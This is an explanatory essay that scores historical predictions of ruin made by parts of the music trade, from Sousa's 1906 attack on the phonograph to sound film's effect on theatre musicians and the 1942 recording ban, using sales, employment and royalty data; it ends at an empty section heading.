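# How accurate were the music industry's predictions of ruin from new technology?

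## Who earned money from music, and what threatened it

The music industry is a loose name for several trades that earn money when people write, play, record, sell or listen to music. Since 1906, when the American bandleader John Philip Sousa attacked the phonograph and the player piano in a magazine essay, people in these trades have periodically warned that a new technology would ruin them. They have said this about radio, the blank cassette, sampling, the MP3 file and streaming. Many of their colleagues saw no danger, or saw a new source of income. Musicians now make similar predictions about AI, and the old predictions are the nearest thing to a track record for judging the new ones.

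Different groups earn money from music, and the same invention can wipe out one group's income while increasing another's. People who issue these warnings tend to speak of "music" or "the industry" as if all that income went to a single group.

### The trades and their incomes

Until the early twentieth century, composers, songwriters and their publishers earned their money mainly from sheet music, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace*. A song generally sold for 10 cents a copy, and by 1919 the Woolworth's chain alone was selling more than 200 million copies. A songwriter usually gives part of the copyright to a publisher, who promotes the song, collects the money and keeps a share, traditionally half. The publisher may also pay an advance. Public performances bring in separate fees, which Congress gave composers the right to charge in 1897. Before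 that, the trade had treated performances mostly as a way to sell sheet music. Societies such as ASCAP and BMI now collect these fees from broadcasters, bars and concert venues.

Performers earn money in different ways. A featured artist, the singer or band named on the record, typically signs with a record company for an advance and then a share of royalties, and also earns from touring and merchandise. A session musician, who plays on other people's records, usually earns an hourly rate. If record sales fall, the featured artist loses money directly, while the session musician loses money only if companies book fewer sessions. Many other musicians played live for a wage. *From Music Publishing to MP3* (Garofalo, 1999) describes how studio orchestras supplied the music on American network radio until independent stations looked for something cheaper. In 1950 the New York station WINS announced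 that it would broadcast only records, despite strong objections from the musicians' union.

Record companies pay for, promote and distribute recordings, and usually end up owning the copyright in them. They earn money from sales and licences. For the first half of the twentieth century they had less power than music publishers. According to Garofalo, records overtook sheet music as the industry's main product only around 1950, and record companies then replaced publishers as its centre of power.

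Instrument makers, teachers and shops complete the list. The historian James Parton wrote in 1867 that only the kitchen stove mattered more than the piano to the American home, and American Heritage's *The Piano In The Parlor* (2026) puts piano sales at the time at 25,000 a year, excluding imports. Their work gives these groups no copyright, so they get nothing when lawmakers settle a dispute over new technology by ordering a royalty, as they often have. Their interests can also clash with those of their suppliers. In 1997 Capitol Records planned to sell a Duran Duran single over the internet a month before the album reached the shops. Retailers saw this as a threat to their sales, and Capitol backed down.

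### Two copyrights in one recording

Almost every commercial recording of a song contains two pieces of property, usually owned by different people. The musical work is the tune and any words, and the sound recording is the particular performance captured on disc, tape or file.

*The Music Royalty System Today*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, uses the example of "Take It Easy", which the Eagles released in 1972. Jackson Browne and Glenn Frey wrote the song and share half of its copyright, and the publisher Warner/Chappell holds the other half. The band's record company, Asylum, owns the recording. Browne released his own version in 1973, and that recording also belonged to Asylum. Because both recordings are of the same song, the song's owners earn money from both.

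American law gives the owner of a song far stronger rights than the owner of a recording. Songs have had federal copyright since 1831. Congress extended it to recordings in 1971, but only to those made from 15 February 1972 onwards. The owner of a song can charge when anyone performs it in public, whereas the owner of a recording can charge only for digital transmissions, under a right that Congress added in 1995. An AM or FM station therefore pays for the songs it broadcasts but pays nothing to the singers or their record companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* (2025) explains. When such a station plays the Eagles' "Take It Easy", Browne and Frey earn money as writers and the rest of the band earns none. In July 2026 Gene Simmons of the band Kiss and 57 other artists called on Congress to pass a bill that would make stations pay for recordings. *58 Music Icons Demand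 Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms* (Houghton, 2026) puts the amount at stake at $300 million a year.

The copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds. A guitarist may closely imitate Jimi Hendrix's version of "The Star-Spangled Banner" without infringing the copyright in Hendrix's recording. Sampling generally requires permission because it copies part of the recording itself.

### Royalties and the compulsory licence

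A royalty is a payment to the owner of a work for the right to use it, often a fixed amount per copy. Normally the owner and the user negotiate the royalty, and the owner may refuse permission. Under a compulsory licence, the owner cannot refuse anyone who pays a fee set under the law and meets the conditions.

The first compulsory licence in American copyright law came out of a dispute over piano rolls, the perforated paper that operates a player piano. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of a song, because human beings could not "see and read" it. Roll makers therefore owed composers nothing. Congress overrode the Court a year later and gave composers a right over mechanical copies. But legislators had also heard that the Aeolian Company, which made player pianos, was trying to monopolise rolls by buying exclusive rights from publishers. So they added a compulsory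 licence that let any firm make rolls or records of a song for 2 cents a copy, a fifth of the usual price of the sheet music. The rule survives in amended form. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 50*, copyright in a song still includes the right to make the first recording, and after that other people may record it if they pay.

The fee has risen far less than prices. Congress raised it to 2.75 cents in 1976. For 2026, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) sets it at 13.1 cents per song on each disc or download, or 2.52 cents per minute of playing time if that is more. The original 2 cents, set in 1909, would have been worth over 50 cents by 2015, according to a figure the U.S. Copyright Office took from the head of the publishers' trade association. Songwriters therefore now get at most about a quarter of the 1909 fee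 per copy in real terms, although their income also depends on the number of copies. During the long revision that led to the 1976 Act, the head of the Copyright Office proposed abolishing the licence, but publishers and composers chose to keep it and take the extra three-quarters of a cent.

A separate compulsory licence covers recordings on internet and satellite radio, where the listener does not pick the song. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*, $50 of every $100 in royalties goes to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, and $45 goes to the featured artist. Session musicians share $2.50, and backing singers share another $2.50. A technology can therefore bring in new money while most of the people who played on the records receive very little of it.

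### Six technologies

Taintor, in *Chronology*, a 2004 timeline for the American public broadcaster PBS, gives most of the dates below.

| Technology | Whose income it touched | What people could do that they could not do before |
|---|---|---|
| Player piano and phonograph (phonograph invented 1877; both popular in homes from the 1900s) | Composers and publishers, teachers, piano makers, live musicians | Hear a piece at home when nobody in the house could play it |
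| Radio (regular commercial broadcasts from 1920) | Record companies, live musicians, songwriters and publishers | Hear distant performers without paying for each piece |
| Home taping (Philips cassette, 1964) | Record companies, songwriters, featured artists, record shops | Copy a record or a broadcast cheaply, and later carry it around |
| Sampling (widespread in the 1980s) | Owners of existing songs and recordings, session musicians | Build a new record out of the sounds of old ones |
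| MP3 sharing (format 1990; Napster 1999) | Record companies, songwriters, featured artists, record shops | Send a song to strangers anywhere, at almost no cost |
| Streaming (first major service 1995; dominant by 2017) | Everyone with a share in a song or a recording, and record shops | Play almost any recording at once without owning a copy |

The middle column lists groups whose income the technology affected, for better or worse. Many composers, for example, were happy to sell rights to the piano-roll companies because rolls brought them a bigger audience (National Park Service, *Player Piano*).

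How long a new technology takes to affect anyone's income also varies a good deal. Streaming existed in 1995, but in 2011 streaming and similar digital services still brought in only about 9% of US recorded-music revenue. Their share reached about 67% in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018). In 2005 there was still almost no evidence for judging a 1995 forecast about streaming.

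The incumbents also change over time. An incumbent is a person, firm or trade already earning a living in the market a new technology enters. Record companies were newcomers when Sousa wrote. By the 1920s they were incumbents, and they hurried to draw up contracts to keep their major artists off the radio. By the 1950s they were giving disc jockeys free records in the hope of a hit.

### False alarms and misses

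A prediction of ruin is an incumbent's claim that a new technology will destroy, or nearly destroy, the income, jobs or output of a named group. For example, Musicology Now quotes Sousa's claim that music teachers would be "without field or calling". A dismissal is a claim that the technology will not matter to the existing trade. A publisher who called the piano roll a toy, for example, would have been dismissing it.

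A workable test is to count a prediction of ruin as correct if the group lost at least half of its inflation-adjusted income, jobs or output within the time the forecaster stated, or within 15 years if the forecaster stated none.

A false alarm is a prediction of ruin with no ruin after it. Home taping is the obvious candidate. Record companies began an industry-wide campaign against it in the late 1970s, when their sales were sliding, and the 1980s then brought what Taintor describes as the most explosive boom in the history of recorded sound, as listeners replaced their vinyl with compact discs. (Whether the companies would have earned even more in a world without cassettes is a harder problem.)

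The player-piano makers are probably an example of a miss, meaning ruin that the trade did not predict. Sousa had treated their machine as the threat, but their own business collapsed after the phonograph and radio drew customers away. According to a post on the mailing list Mechanical Music Digest, player-piano sales fell 81% before the stock-market crash of 1929. The post is not a strong source for that figure, but the sharp decline is not in doubt. Its cause is less certain. In a Harvard Business School analysis from the period, quoted in the same post, people in the piano trade blamed cars, cinemas and the move to city apartments as well as the phonograph and radio.

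One reading of this history is that the industry always raises false alarms, with each generation of incumbents predicting the end of a trade that then survives and often grows. A rival reading is that the warnings were often right that somebody would lose out, and later observers overlook this because the losers are no longer in the business.

Figures from the late 2010s support both sides. The Congressional Research Service reported that US consumers' spending on recorded music in 2017 was still nearly two-thirds below its 1999 peak after inflation. That loss is well past the threshold for ruin, though the comparison spans more than 15 years. In *Money for Something*, an update of the same study, Scherer (2021) found that streaming alone brought in $8.8 billion in 2019, more than the whole US recording industry had earned in 2017.

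Total industry revenue can recover while record shops stay shut, so it cannot show whether the predictions were accurate. Calling the warnings false alarms requires evidence that the threatened groups themselves survived. The opposite view, that the warnings were right, is too easy to support because somebody loses whenever a market changes. A forecaster deserves credit only if the people who lost were the ones the forecast was about.

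## Scoring a prediction of ruin: Sousa in 1906

The first step in scoring a prediction, before looking at what happened, is to write down who made it, when, who was expected to lose, how much, by what date, and on what condition.

The next step is to check whether the named group lost half of its income, jobs or output in the time allowed. If it didn't, the verdict is "not borne out", whatever the cause of any smaller loss. If it did, the verdict is "borne out" when the evidence points mainly to the technology, and "loss occurred but cause disputed" when a war, a slump or a change in fashion could explain the loss about as well. A claim that names nothing countable is "too vague to score". A conditional forecast, which holds only if something else (usually the law) stays the same, gets the same verdict if the condition lapses before anyone can test it.

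The threshold of one half is a convention, but piano sales show the problem with a much lower one. Bluebook of Pianos' *U.S. Piano Sales History*, which draws on trade-association figures, puts American sales at 336,547 in 1919, 221,210 in 1921 and 347,589 in 1923. With a threshold of one third, the piano trade would count as ruined in 1921 and fully recovered two years later, when it had only been through a recession. With a threshold of 90%, a warning would count as a false alarm even if a trade lost four jobs in five. The drawback of choosing half is that it ignores losses of 30 or 40%, which can easily end a career.

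The starting point matters nearly as much. The fairest baseline is the last figure before the forecast, because measuring from a later peak would overstate any fall from the level the forecaster knew. For a 1906 forecast about pianos, that is the 1904 figure.

### Six claims and some jokes

Sousa (1906) attacked both player pianos and phonographs in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*. He said that he was willing to be called an alarmist and that personal interest partly swayed him. He gave no dates, so each of his claims is scored on whether it had come true by 1921, 15 years later.

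Much of the essay is comedy. Sousa asked whether the national chest would shrink, and he pictured a regiment going to war behind a huge phonograph on a 100-horsepower automobile. He had tried some of this material on Congress that June, when he testified that the vocal cords would go the way of the ape's tail. *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009), a study of his part in the copyright campaign, reports that the official record notes laughter. A statement can reasonably be treated as a joke if the speaker would not have been embarrassed to be wrong, and nobody was going to hold Sousa to a prediction about shrinking chests. Leaving out the jokes does not always favour him. It also removes his image of a couple in a canoe with a gramophone playing love songs, though this was hardly a forecast, since he had just told Congress that every yacht in one large harbour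 carried a machine.

Six claims are left once the jokes are gone.

| Claim | Who or what would lose | Loss predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs will disappear | People who play and sing at home | All of them | Not borne out |
| Music teachers will lose their calling | Singing and instrumental teachers | "A host" of them | Not borne out |
| People no longer buy cheap instruments as they did | Makers and sellers of pianos, violins, guitars, mandolins and banjos | Unstated, but already under way | Not borne out |
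| The country band is doomed | Town bands | All of them | Too vague to score |
| Musical taste will deteriorate | American music | "Marked" | Too vague to score |
| Unpaid composers will stop writing | Composers, and everyone who uses their work | All new work | Too vague to score (the condition lapsed in 1909) |

### Pianos

Sousa's claim about cheap instruments is the easiest to check because he made it in the present tense. He wrote that the cheaper instruments of the home were "no longer being purchased as formerly" because automatic devices were taking their place. For pianos, this was wrong when he wrote it. Bluebook of Pianos gives sales of 171,138 in 1900, 261,197 in 1904 and 364,545 in 1909, the highest figure in the series. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Musical Instruments and Materials* also records a rise in the number of wage earners in the piano and organ industry, from 33,081 in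 1904 to 38,020 in 1909. Sousa could have seen this growth coming, since the number of pianos in American homes had grown more than five times as fast as the population during the 1890s, according to American Heritage.

Sousa may have had a stronger case with other instruments. Fabricant's *The Output of Individual Manufacturing Industries* (1940) uses census data to trace American factory output from 1899 to 1937. Production of reed organs, the small bellows-driven organs that many families kept in the parlour, peaked at 113,000 in 1904 and then fell steadily until 1931. In the early 1930s it never passed 2,000 a year, which is ruin by any threshold. But Sousa did not list the organ among the endangered instruments, and the booming popularity of the piano is at least as likely a cause as the phonograph. For the violins, guitars and banjos that he did list, the evidence is thin. Instruments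 other than pianos and organs made up 0.05% of the value added by American manufacturing in 1899 and 0.03% in 1909. Since manufacturing as a whole was growing fast, those shares are compatible with flat sales, but they are too coarse to show more.

Total piano sales also don't show that a growing share of the pianos could play themselves, which bears directly on Sousa's worry. The figures from 1921 onwards in this table are Census Bureau statistics reproduced by Mechanical Music Digest. The 1909 split is approximate. It comes from *1909 Production of Player Pianos* (Finger, 2001), which copies it, with some digit errors, from a 1914 reference book.

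| Year | All new pianos | Player pianos | Pianos without a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 364,545 | about 35,000 | about 330,000 |
| 1921 | 221,210 | 114,288 | 106,922 |
| 1923 | 347,589 | 194,855 | 152,734 |
| 1925 | 306,584 | 168,393 | 138,191 |
| 1927 | 218,140 | 95,454 | 122,686 |
| 1929 | 130,973 | 37,004 | 93,969 |
| 1931 | 51,370 | 2,744 | 48,626 |

In 1921, at the end of Sousa's 15 years, total piano sales were 15% below those of 1904. Sales of ordinary pianos were down by as much as 59%, depending on how many of the pianos sold in 1904 were player pianos. If Sousa had predicted that the hand-played piano would lose half its market, he could have been right, but only by luck, because by 1923, with the recession over, the fall from 1904 was at most 42%. Counting every player piano as a loss to amateur music is also harsh, because a player piano has a keyboard that anybody in the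 house can use.

Fabricant found that ordinary uprights peaked in 1909, while player uprights kept growing until 1923. Even in that boom year, Americans bought fewer than half as many ordinary pianos as they had in 1909. Sousa was wrong that the decline had already begun, but the competitor he identified soon took more than half the market.

Piano sales did worse over the longer term, but the cause is no clearer. They fell to a low of 27,274 in 1932, about 90% below 1904. But this was 26 years after the essay and during the Depression, so at best it would count as "loss occurred but cause disputed". Sales then recovered to 159,824 in 1941 and 282,172 in 1978, before falling to 62,536 in 2007. They never returned to their 1909 level, although the population more than tripled.

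### Teachers and amateurs

Sousa argued that once children could hear music at home without effort, they would stop practising, amateurs would disappear, and teachers would have nobody to teach. If he was right, the number of music teachers should have dropped sharply.

The census counted musicians and music teachers as one occupation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* gives 139,112 of them in 1910, 130,165 in 1920 and 165,044 in 1930. A later Bureau compilation, *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, gives 92,000 for 1900 and 167,000 for 1940. The 1900 figure is less reliable, because the Bureau warned in *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930* that some counts from before 1910 are "only roughly comparable" with later ones. These figures do not look like ruin. The occupation shrank by 6% between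 1910 and 1920, or by about 17% as a share of all workers, and then grew by more than a quarter over the next decade.

This evidence is limited because a rise in the number of performers could hide a fall in the number of teachers. Suppose that half the people in the 1910 count, about 70,000, were teachers, and that half of those had left the trade by 1920. The number of performers would then have had to grow by some 26,000, or more than a third, to produce the 1920 total. That isn't impossible, since silent cinemas were hiring musicians in those years. A headcount also doesn't show whether the teachers who stayed in the trade lost pupils. "Not borne out" is the right verdict for teachers on these numbers, but it is less secure than the one for piano sales.

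The occupational census covers only people who work for a living, so it doesn't count amateurs. Sousa's claim that it was "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely" has failed if taken literally, since 62,536 people bought pianos in 2007, and at least some of them presumably meant to play. A fairer question is whether at least half of America's amateurs had given up by 1921, and the indirect evidence suggests they had not. Music teaching and performing kept most of their workforce, and total piano sales were down by much less than half, even in a recession. Pianos also last for decades, so a household that did not buy one in 1921 may well still have been playing the one it bought in 1909.

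If amateur playing did later fall by half, it would be hard to say why. Sousa himself cited a writer in the London *Spectator* who blamed the decline of home music in Britain partly on young women's new love of athletics. Warfield records that at the June hearings, Senator Reed Smoot suggested people sang less because they no longer lived so close to nature. Sousa replied, "That is very true", and then returned to the subject of the talking machine.

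### Bands, taste and composers

Sousa wrote that the country band, with its gay uniforms and benefit concerts, was "apparently doomed to vanish". He did not distinguish the band as a town institution, which local merchants paid for and turned out to hear, from the habit of playing brass instruments together. Once American schools took up bands on a large scale, a cornet player who would have joined the town band might play at school instead, so town bands could decline without any decline in brass playing. A count of town bands in 1906 and 1921 would therefore test his prediction only if he meant the town institution, which he left unclear.

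Sousa's prediction of a "marked deterioration in American music and musical taste" can't be scored, because people would measure it differently. But after *Etude* magazine arranged for him to meet Thomas Edison in 1923, Sousa declared that Edison's talking machine had done more for good taste in music than any other agency in the world. He said he had noticed that people in isolated places now knew music they had never had a chance to hear.

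Sousa's last prediction was that if composers went on receiving nothing from rolls and records, a situation was "almost sure to arise" in which they would lose all incentive to write, or would keep their work in manuscript. The 1909 Copyright Act gave them a royalty, so the prediction can only be tested on the years before that, and only weakly. Columbia was recording the Marine Band under Sousa by 1890, composers got nothing from such records, and Sousa kept composing. But he was also selling a great deal of sheet music, so he still had an incentive to write.

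The threat to withhold music had a better precedent. In 1879 Gilbert and Sullivan, tired of unauthorised American productions, declined to publish even a piano version of *The Pirates of Penzance*. Their lawyers prevented most unauthorised productions, but according to Warfield the operetta never became as popular as *H.M.S. Pinafore*, which anybody could buy and play at home. Sousa himself had arranged and conducted an unauthorised production of *Pinafore*.

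### The fate of the player piano

By 1923 player pianos made up 56% of the pianos Americans bought. Sales fell by 14% over the next two years and by 43% over the two after that, and American Heritage's *Day of the Player Piano* (2024) reports that factories shipped none in 1932. An editorial note to Tuttle's *Annual Player Piano Production Overseas* (2001) suggests that the likely cause was the electric phonograph, which arrived around 1926. Until then only a piano was loud enough for a lively dance at home. The timing fits the steep drop between 1925 and 1927, but the decline had started before the electric phonograph went on sale. Player pianos later had a small revival, with 11,458 sold in 1984.

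### A forecast made to win a law

Sousa's essay is an advocacy forecast, a prediction someone makes to win a decision, such as a new law. He wrote that a copyright bill before Congress was "the immediate occasion of the present article". The bill would have given composers the sole right to allow mechanical copies of their work.

Warfield shows how deliberate the campaign was. The composer Victor Herbert organised composers behind the bill and recruited Sousa for his fame. At the hearings Sousa made a legal argument, that a record was a kind of "writing" under the Constitution, and a moral one, that companies were making thousands of copies from a single purchased score. Record-company representatives answered both. A lawyer for the American Graphophone Company said that it had paid for the sheet music and owed no more, just as Sousa owed nothing further to the maker of a cornet each time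 somebody played it. Sousa's third argument was the prediction about amateurs. In Warfield's reading, he used it because he had learned from the *Pinafore* years that the public would not give up cheap tunes over a legal or ethical point.

Sousa had used the same method in London a year earlier, in a campaign against pirated sheet music, but had named different victims. He told readers of the *Daily Telegraph* that his decision to cancel an operetta affected the livelihoods of at least 300 people, including stagehands and the men who carried advertising boards. In America, where many people were uneasy about city life and machines, he spoke of lullabies, village bands and the fireside. He seems to have chosen his victims partly according to what each audience would be sorry to lose.

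Critics at the time said the bill wouldn't prevent the harm Sousa predicted. He feared the end of home music, one newspaper pointed out, but the bill only required phonograph companies to pay composers. A child who gives up the piano because of the phonograph does so whether or not the composer gets a royalty. Such a mismatch is a useful sign that a prediction was made to win support for a measure, though the critics overstated it a little. An exclusive right would have let composers refuse permission, and Sousa hinted that his name might then appear less often in the catalogues. But he doesn't seem to have planned to refuse for long. When a committee member asked him that December whether he had contracts with talking-machine companies, he answered, "I have not yet, but I will."

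His opponents also called him a hypocrite, since the Sousa Band had released several hundred recordings by 1905. Sousa replied that he had never been in the gramophone company's office. This was a weak defence but technically a fair one, because the band made roughly 1,770 recordings and he conducted at only three sessions, all three after the 1906 hearings. Warfield thinks Sousa's main motive was financial but that he may also have been sincere. Amateurs bought his marches to play at home and then bought tickets to hear him conduct them, so he had good reason to watch for any sign that they were giving up playing.

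Sousa's opponents had equally obvious motives. The Talking Machine World's *John Philip Sousa Still Alarmed* (1906) appeared in a trade paper that ran advertisements for phonograph horns and record brushes around its articles. It accused Sousa of a "one-sided view" and "narrowness of vision", reprinted long stretches of his essay, and answered his prediction that composers would stop writing with "My, my, how sad!" Its one real argument was that the machines brought great music to people in every part of the country. It did not mention that piano output was rising quickly, which was the obvious reply to Sousa. Edison himself replied in the Edison Phonograph Monthly (1906). He denied that the talking machine would cause a decline in piano playing, and said that records increased the sales of Sousa's music wherever they went.

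### What a motive does to a forecast

Sousa's motive affected how much a listener could learn from his forecast, but not whether it was true. Whether amateur musicians vanished depended on what American families did after 1906, and the copyright bill didn't affect most of that.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a composer with a bill before Congress would have a 90% chance of warning that amateurs were about to disappear if that were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. Hearing the warning should then multiply a listener's odds of the disappearance by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. If a piano dealer with no stake in the bill would have a 50% chance of giving the same warning if it were true and a 5% chance if it were false, the dealer's warning should multiply the odds by ten. The dealer's warning is therefore much stronger evidence, even if both warnings use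 the same words and turn out equally right or wrong.

A motive makes a forecast less trustworthy as evidence. Forecasts made for advocacy are probably also less accurate on average, because people choose them to persuade. Someone trying to persuade a committee has reasons to choose the most sympathetic victim, predict total instead of partial loss, and leave out the date. Sousa did all three in his essay, and predicting total loss made his claims easier to refute. A more moderate prediction, that ordinary pianos would lose a large part of their market to player pianos within 20 years, would have scored well but done very little for the bill.

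When Sousa praised Edison in 1923, he had his royalty and, as Warfield notes, no longer mentioned the amateurs. This seems to be a further sign that his forecast served the campaign. But he had also seen 17 more years of evidence and may have changed his mind because of it, as a good forecaster should. The two explanations are hard to separate.

Motive does not explain all of Sousa's errors. He wrote that as amateurs disappeared, "only the mechanical device and the professional executant" would be left. He worried in passing about dance orchestras, but he mostly assumed that professional musicians would still have work. Warning that they were in danger too would have helped his case, and it would have been correct, because sound film put thousands of theatre musicians out of work two decades later.

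## Radio, sound film and the question of who was ruined

In about 1933 ASCAP, the society that collects performance fees for American songwriters and publishers, published a brochure called "The Murder of Music". *How Music Is Murdered* (1933), an article in New Zealand's *Evening Star* newspaper, summarises its main claims. Theatres had employed 19,000 musicians in 1925 but only 3,000 in 1932. A hit song used to last sixteen months and sell 1,156,000 copies, but radio stations now played hits so often that they lasted only three months. People were buying fewer pianos, phonographs, records and song sheets, and composers were earning less. The radio audience had grown from 16 million in 1925 to 60 million in 1930. By ASCAP's own figures, many of the people who supplied music were losing their livelihoods while more people than ever were hearing it.

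ASCAP's brochure mostly described losses it said had already happened, whereas Sousa's essay was a forecast. By 1933 theatre jobs and record sales had fallen so far that a further drop would hardly have mattered, and record sales soon began to rise. Judged only as a forecast, the brochure would look like a false alarm. It is fairer to ask whether the losses had really happened, and whether radio or film had caused them. ASCAP was also fighting the broadcasters over fees at the time, so it had the same kind of motive as Sousa. Its job figures are the easiest of its claims to check, because the government had also been counting jobs.

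### Theatre musicians

The theatre musicians owed most of their jobs to an earlier technology, silent film. Silent films needed live music to relieve the monotony, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the American Federation of Musicians. They had increased the number of theatre musicians about tenfold, to 22,000 in 1926. That August Warner Brothers presented the first film with a synchronised musical score, and cinema owners soon had a reason to dismiss their orchestras. Fifteen players at $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost $15,000 at most.

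The best count of the losses comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the August 1931 issue of its Monthly Labor Review. Every working union member owed 2% of their income to a defence fund, and the Bureau based its count on the treasurer's record of how many theatre musicians had paid.

| Year | Musicians working in US theatres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 19,000 | ASCAP, in the Evening Star |
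| 1926 | 22,000 | Leiter |
| 1928–29 | 19,780 | Monthly Labor Review |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 | Monthly Labor Review |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 | Monthly Labor Review |
| 1932 | 3,000 | ASCAP, in the Evening Star |
| 1950 | 4,085 | Leiter |

ASCAP's starting figure is about right for 1929 but too low for the mid-1920s, and dating it to 1925 makes a sudden collapse look like a seven-year decline. Its figure for 1932 also looks too low, since nearly 7,000 more jobs would have had to disappear in little more than a year. Leiter puts the number at around 5,000 for the years after 1930, which is also hard to reconcile with the Bureau's 9,795. Even so, musicians lost just over half their jobs in two years on the Bureau's figures, and about three-quarters if the number then settled at 5,000.

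The Depression makes the effect of sound film harder to measure because it began in the middle of the collapse in musicians' employment. Unemployment figures alone can't separate the two causes. When a member of the British parliament asked how many musicians were out of work because of talking films, the Minister of Labour replied that 4,478 were unemployed and that she had no information about the cause (Hansard, 1931).

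The Bureau addressed this in a second study, published in the November 1931 Monthly Labor Review. It chose Washington, D.C., because it believed the slump had hurt Washington less than any other city of its size, and because every cinema there had installed sound. Under a new agreement between the union and the cinema owners, which took effect in October 1930, cinemas for white audiences dropped 108 of their 178 musicians, or about 60%. Cinemas for Black audiences had dropped 21 of their 23.

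The differences between cinemas are better evidence than the totals. Three large theatres that offered a stage show as well as a film kept 61 of their 78 musicians. Five large theatres that showed only films kept 8 of their 58, and all 8 were organists. A general slump should have led both kinds of theatre to make cuts. A soundtrack makes an orchestra unnecessary only when the film is the whole show, and most of the jobs were lost at the theatres that showed only films.

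The Depression added to the losses elsewhere. The Bureau reported that falling attendance was leading cinemas across the country to drop their vaudeville acts, and musicians lost their jobs along with the acts. But sound film would probably have eliminated more than half of the jobs even without the Depression, since owners would have saved the same wages in a boom. The prediction of ruin for theatre musicians was therefore "borne out".

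A 1906 prediction that film would ruin theatre musicians would have seemed wrong in 1921, when cinemas were hiring as many musicians as they could find, but right in 1931. Even so, the 4,085 theatre musicians left in 1950 probably outnumbered those who worked in theatres before film.

### Where the musicians went

Economists sometimes reply to such figures that workers who lose one job find another, and the Bureau found that this was true of 51 of the 101 white musicians it tried to trace after they lost their jobs in Washington. Eleven had found full-time work in music, 19 had part-time work, such as teaching or playing on the radio, and 21 had jobs outside music. Another 20 had left the city, 22 had found nothing, and the Bureau could not trace the other eight.

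Some of them did well. One man had been studying law while he played, and he started work as a lawyer a week after losing his job. He earned less but preferred his prospects. A pianist with a sideline in advertising did better business once he could give it his full attention. An organist who had earned $62 a week was more typical. He became chief usher at the same theatre for $10, plus $15 for writing its advertisements, and he and his wife gave up their apartment and moved in with her mother.

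Sound film also created jobs, mainly for projectionists. The big cinema chains claimed that their new projectionists outnumbered the 10,000 or so musicians who had lost their jobs. The evidence for this is weak. The projectionists' union, which also included stagehands and studio mechanics, grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, and the Bureau found almost no change in the number of projectionists in Washington. But those already in the trade did very well. Thirty-four assistants on about $15 a week became full operators at $40 to $85. In its national study, the Bureau noted that none of the new projectionists were displaced musicians.

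Radio replaced few of the lost jobs. The president of the musicians' union estimated in 1931 that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from broadcasting, not counting the stars. One Washington station increased its spending on local players from $3,895 in 1929 to $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But over four weeks that April, it paid 81 musicians an average of $63 each in total, when a Washington theatre paid at least $75 a week.

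The census count of musicians and music teachers barely changed between 1930 and 1940, so it shows almost none of this. The 1940 figure covers the "experienced" labour force, which includes people looking for work, so an organist who had been unemployed for a year could still count as a musician.

### The campaign against canned music

The union was slow to see the danger. Leiter writes that its leaders hoped sound film was a fad, and that its president, Joseph Weber, "did not know what to do" and so did nothing. Many orchestras had multiyear contracts, which made it easier to delay. The public warnings began in earnest in 1929, when musicians were already losing their jobs. Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a film trade paper, reported that 5,000 musicians had lost their places. Weber told Time, in *Weber v. Robots*, that 10,000 were out of work.

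Weber's remedy was an advertising campaign that cost nearly a million dollars over two years. The union bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines for cartoons of a robot that plucked a harp, fed instruments into a meat grinder or tried to soothe a baby. It asked readers to join a Music Defense League by mailing in a coupon, and it received more than three million coupons. One New York newspaper asked six people whether they wanted the orchestras back, and five said yes.

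Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces two predictions Weber made in 1931. He said that the ticket seller would soon be the only living thing in a cinema, and that "the public will tire of mechanical music". He was nearly right about the first. Cinemas still had projectionists, but the number of theatre musicians fell again, by more than half from its 1930–31 level. He was wrong about the second, though others shared his hope. The union's journal, International Musician (1931), carried an article from the entertainment paper Billboard describing a gradual swing back to "flesh and blood attractions".

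Weber could foresee the loss of jobs just by comparing the price of an orchestra with the price of a loudspeaker. But to predict whether audiences would revolt, he had to guess what they would pay for, and his own taste misled him. Many people may have said they preferred an orchestra if a reporter asked, but they kept buying tickets to films shown without one.

### The recording ban

James Petrillo, who ran the union's Chicago branch, thought the campaign missed the point. He cared less about whether recorded music debased the art than about who made it. Unlike a coachman displaced by cars, a musician who makes a record creates the product that replaces him. Petrillo concluded that musicians would destroy their own jobs if they kept recording, and that they had a right to stop.

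Weber had resisted a similar demand from the St. Louis branch. He believed nobody could hold back a new technology for long, and he feared the film companies would hire the best players away from the union on annual salaries. In 1937 Petrillo went ahead in Chicago anyway. He admitted recording work might move to other cities, but said someone had to start.

By 1942 Petrillo was president of the whole union, and on 1 August its members stopped recording for the commercial companies. The ban ended in November 1944, when RCA Victor and Columbia, the last large companies to hold out, agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund for hiring musicians.

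The broadcasters denied that there was anything to compensate. The National Association of Broadcasters (1943), their trade body, said Petrillo could not give a single concrete example of a musician radio had displaced. It added that his union had grown by 20,000 members in a decade, to 138,000.

Both points are weaker than they look. The union had 146,326 members in 1929 and 101,111 in 1934, so the broadcasters were measuring growth after a steep fall, and the union was still smaller than before the Depression. Membership is also a poor measure of how much work musicians had. The Washington branch had 748 members in 1931, and 305 of them had other occupations and played for extra income, including 64 government employees and 19 salesmen. As for the missing victims, most radio stations in the late 1930s employed no musicians, according to Leiter. They relied on records and network programmes.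 A station that opens with a record library has no orchestra to dismiss, so nobody can name the musicians it would otherwise have hired.

That doesn't prove Petrillo right either. Many small stations could not have afforded an orchestra and might never have opened without records. Petrillo's prediction is hard to judge for radio because he gave no number or date, and the theatre jobs that best fitted his prediction had disappeared ten years before the ban.

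### Substitutes, complements and record sales

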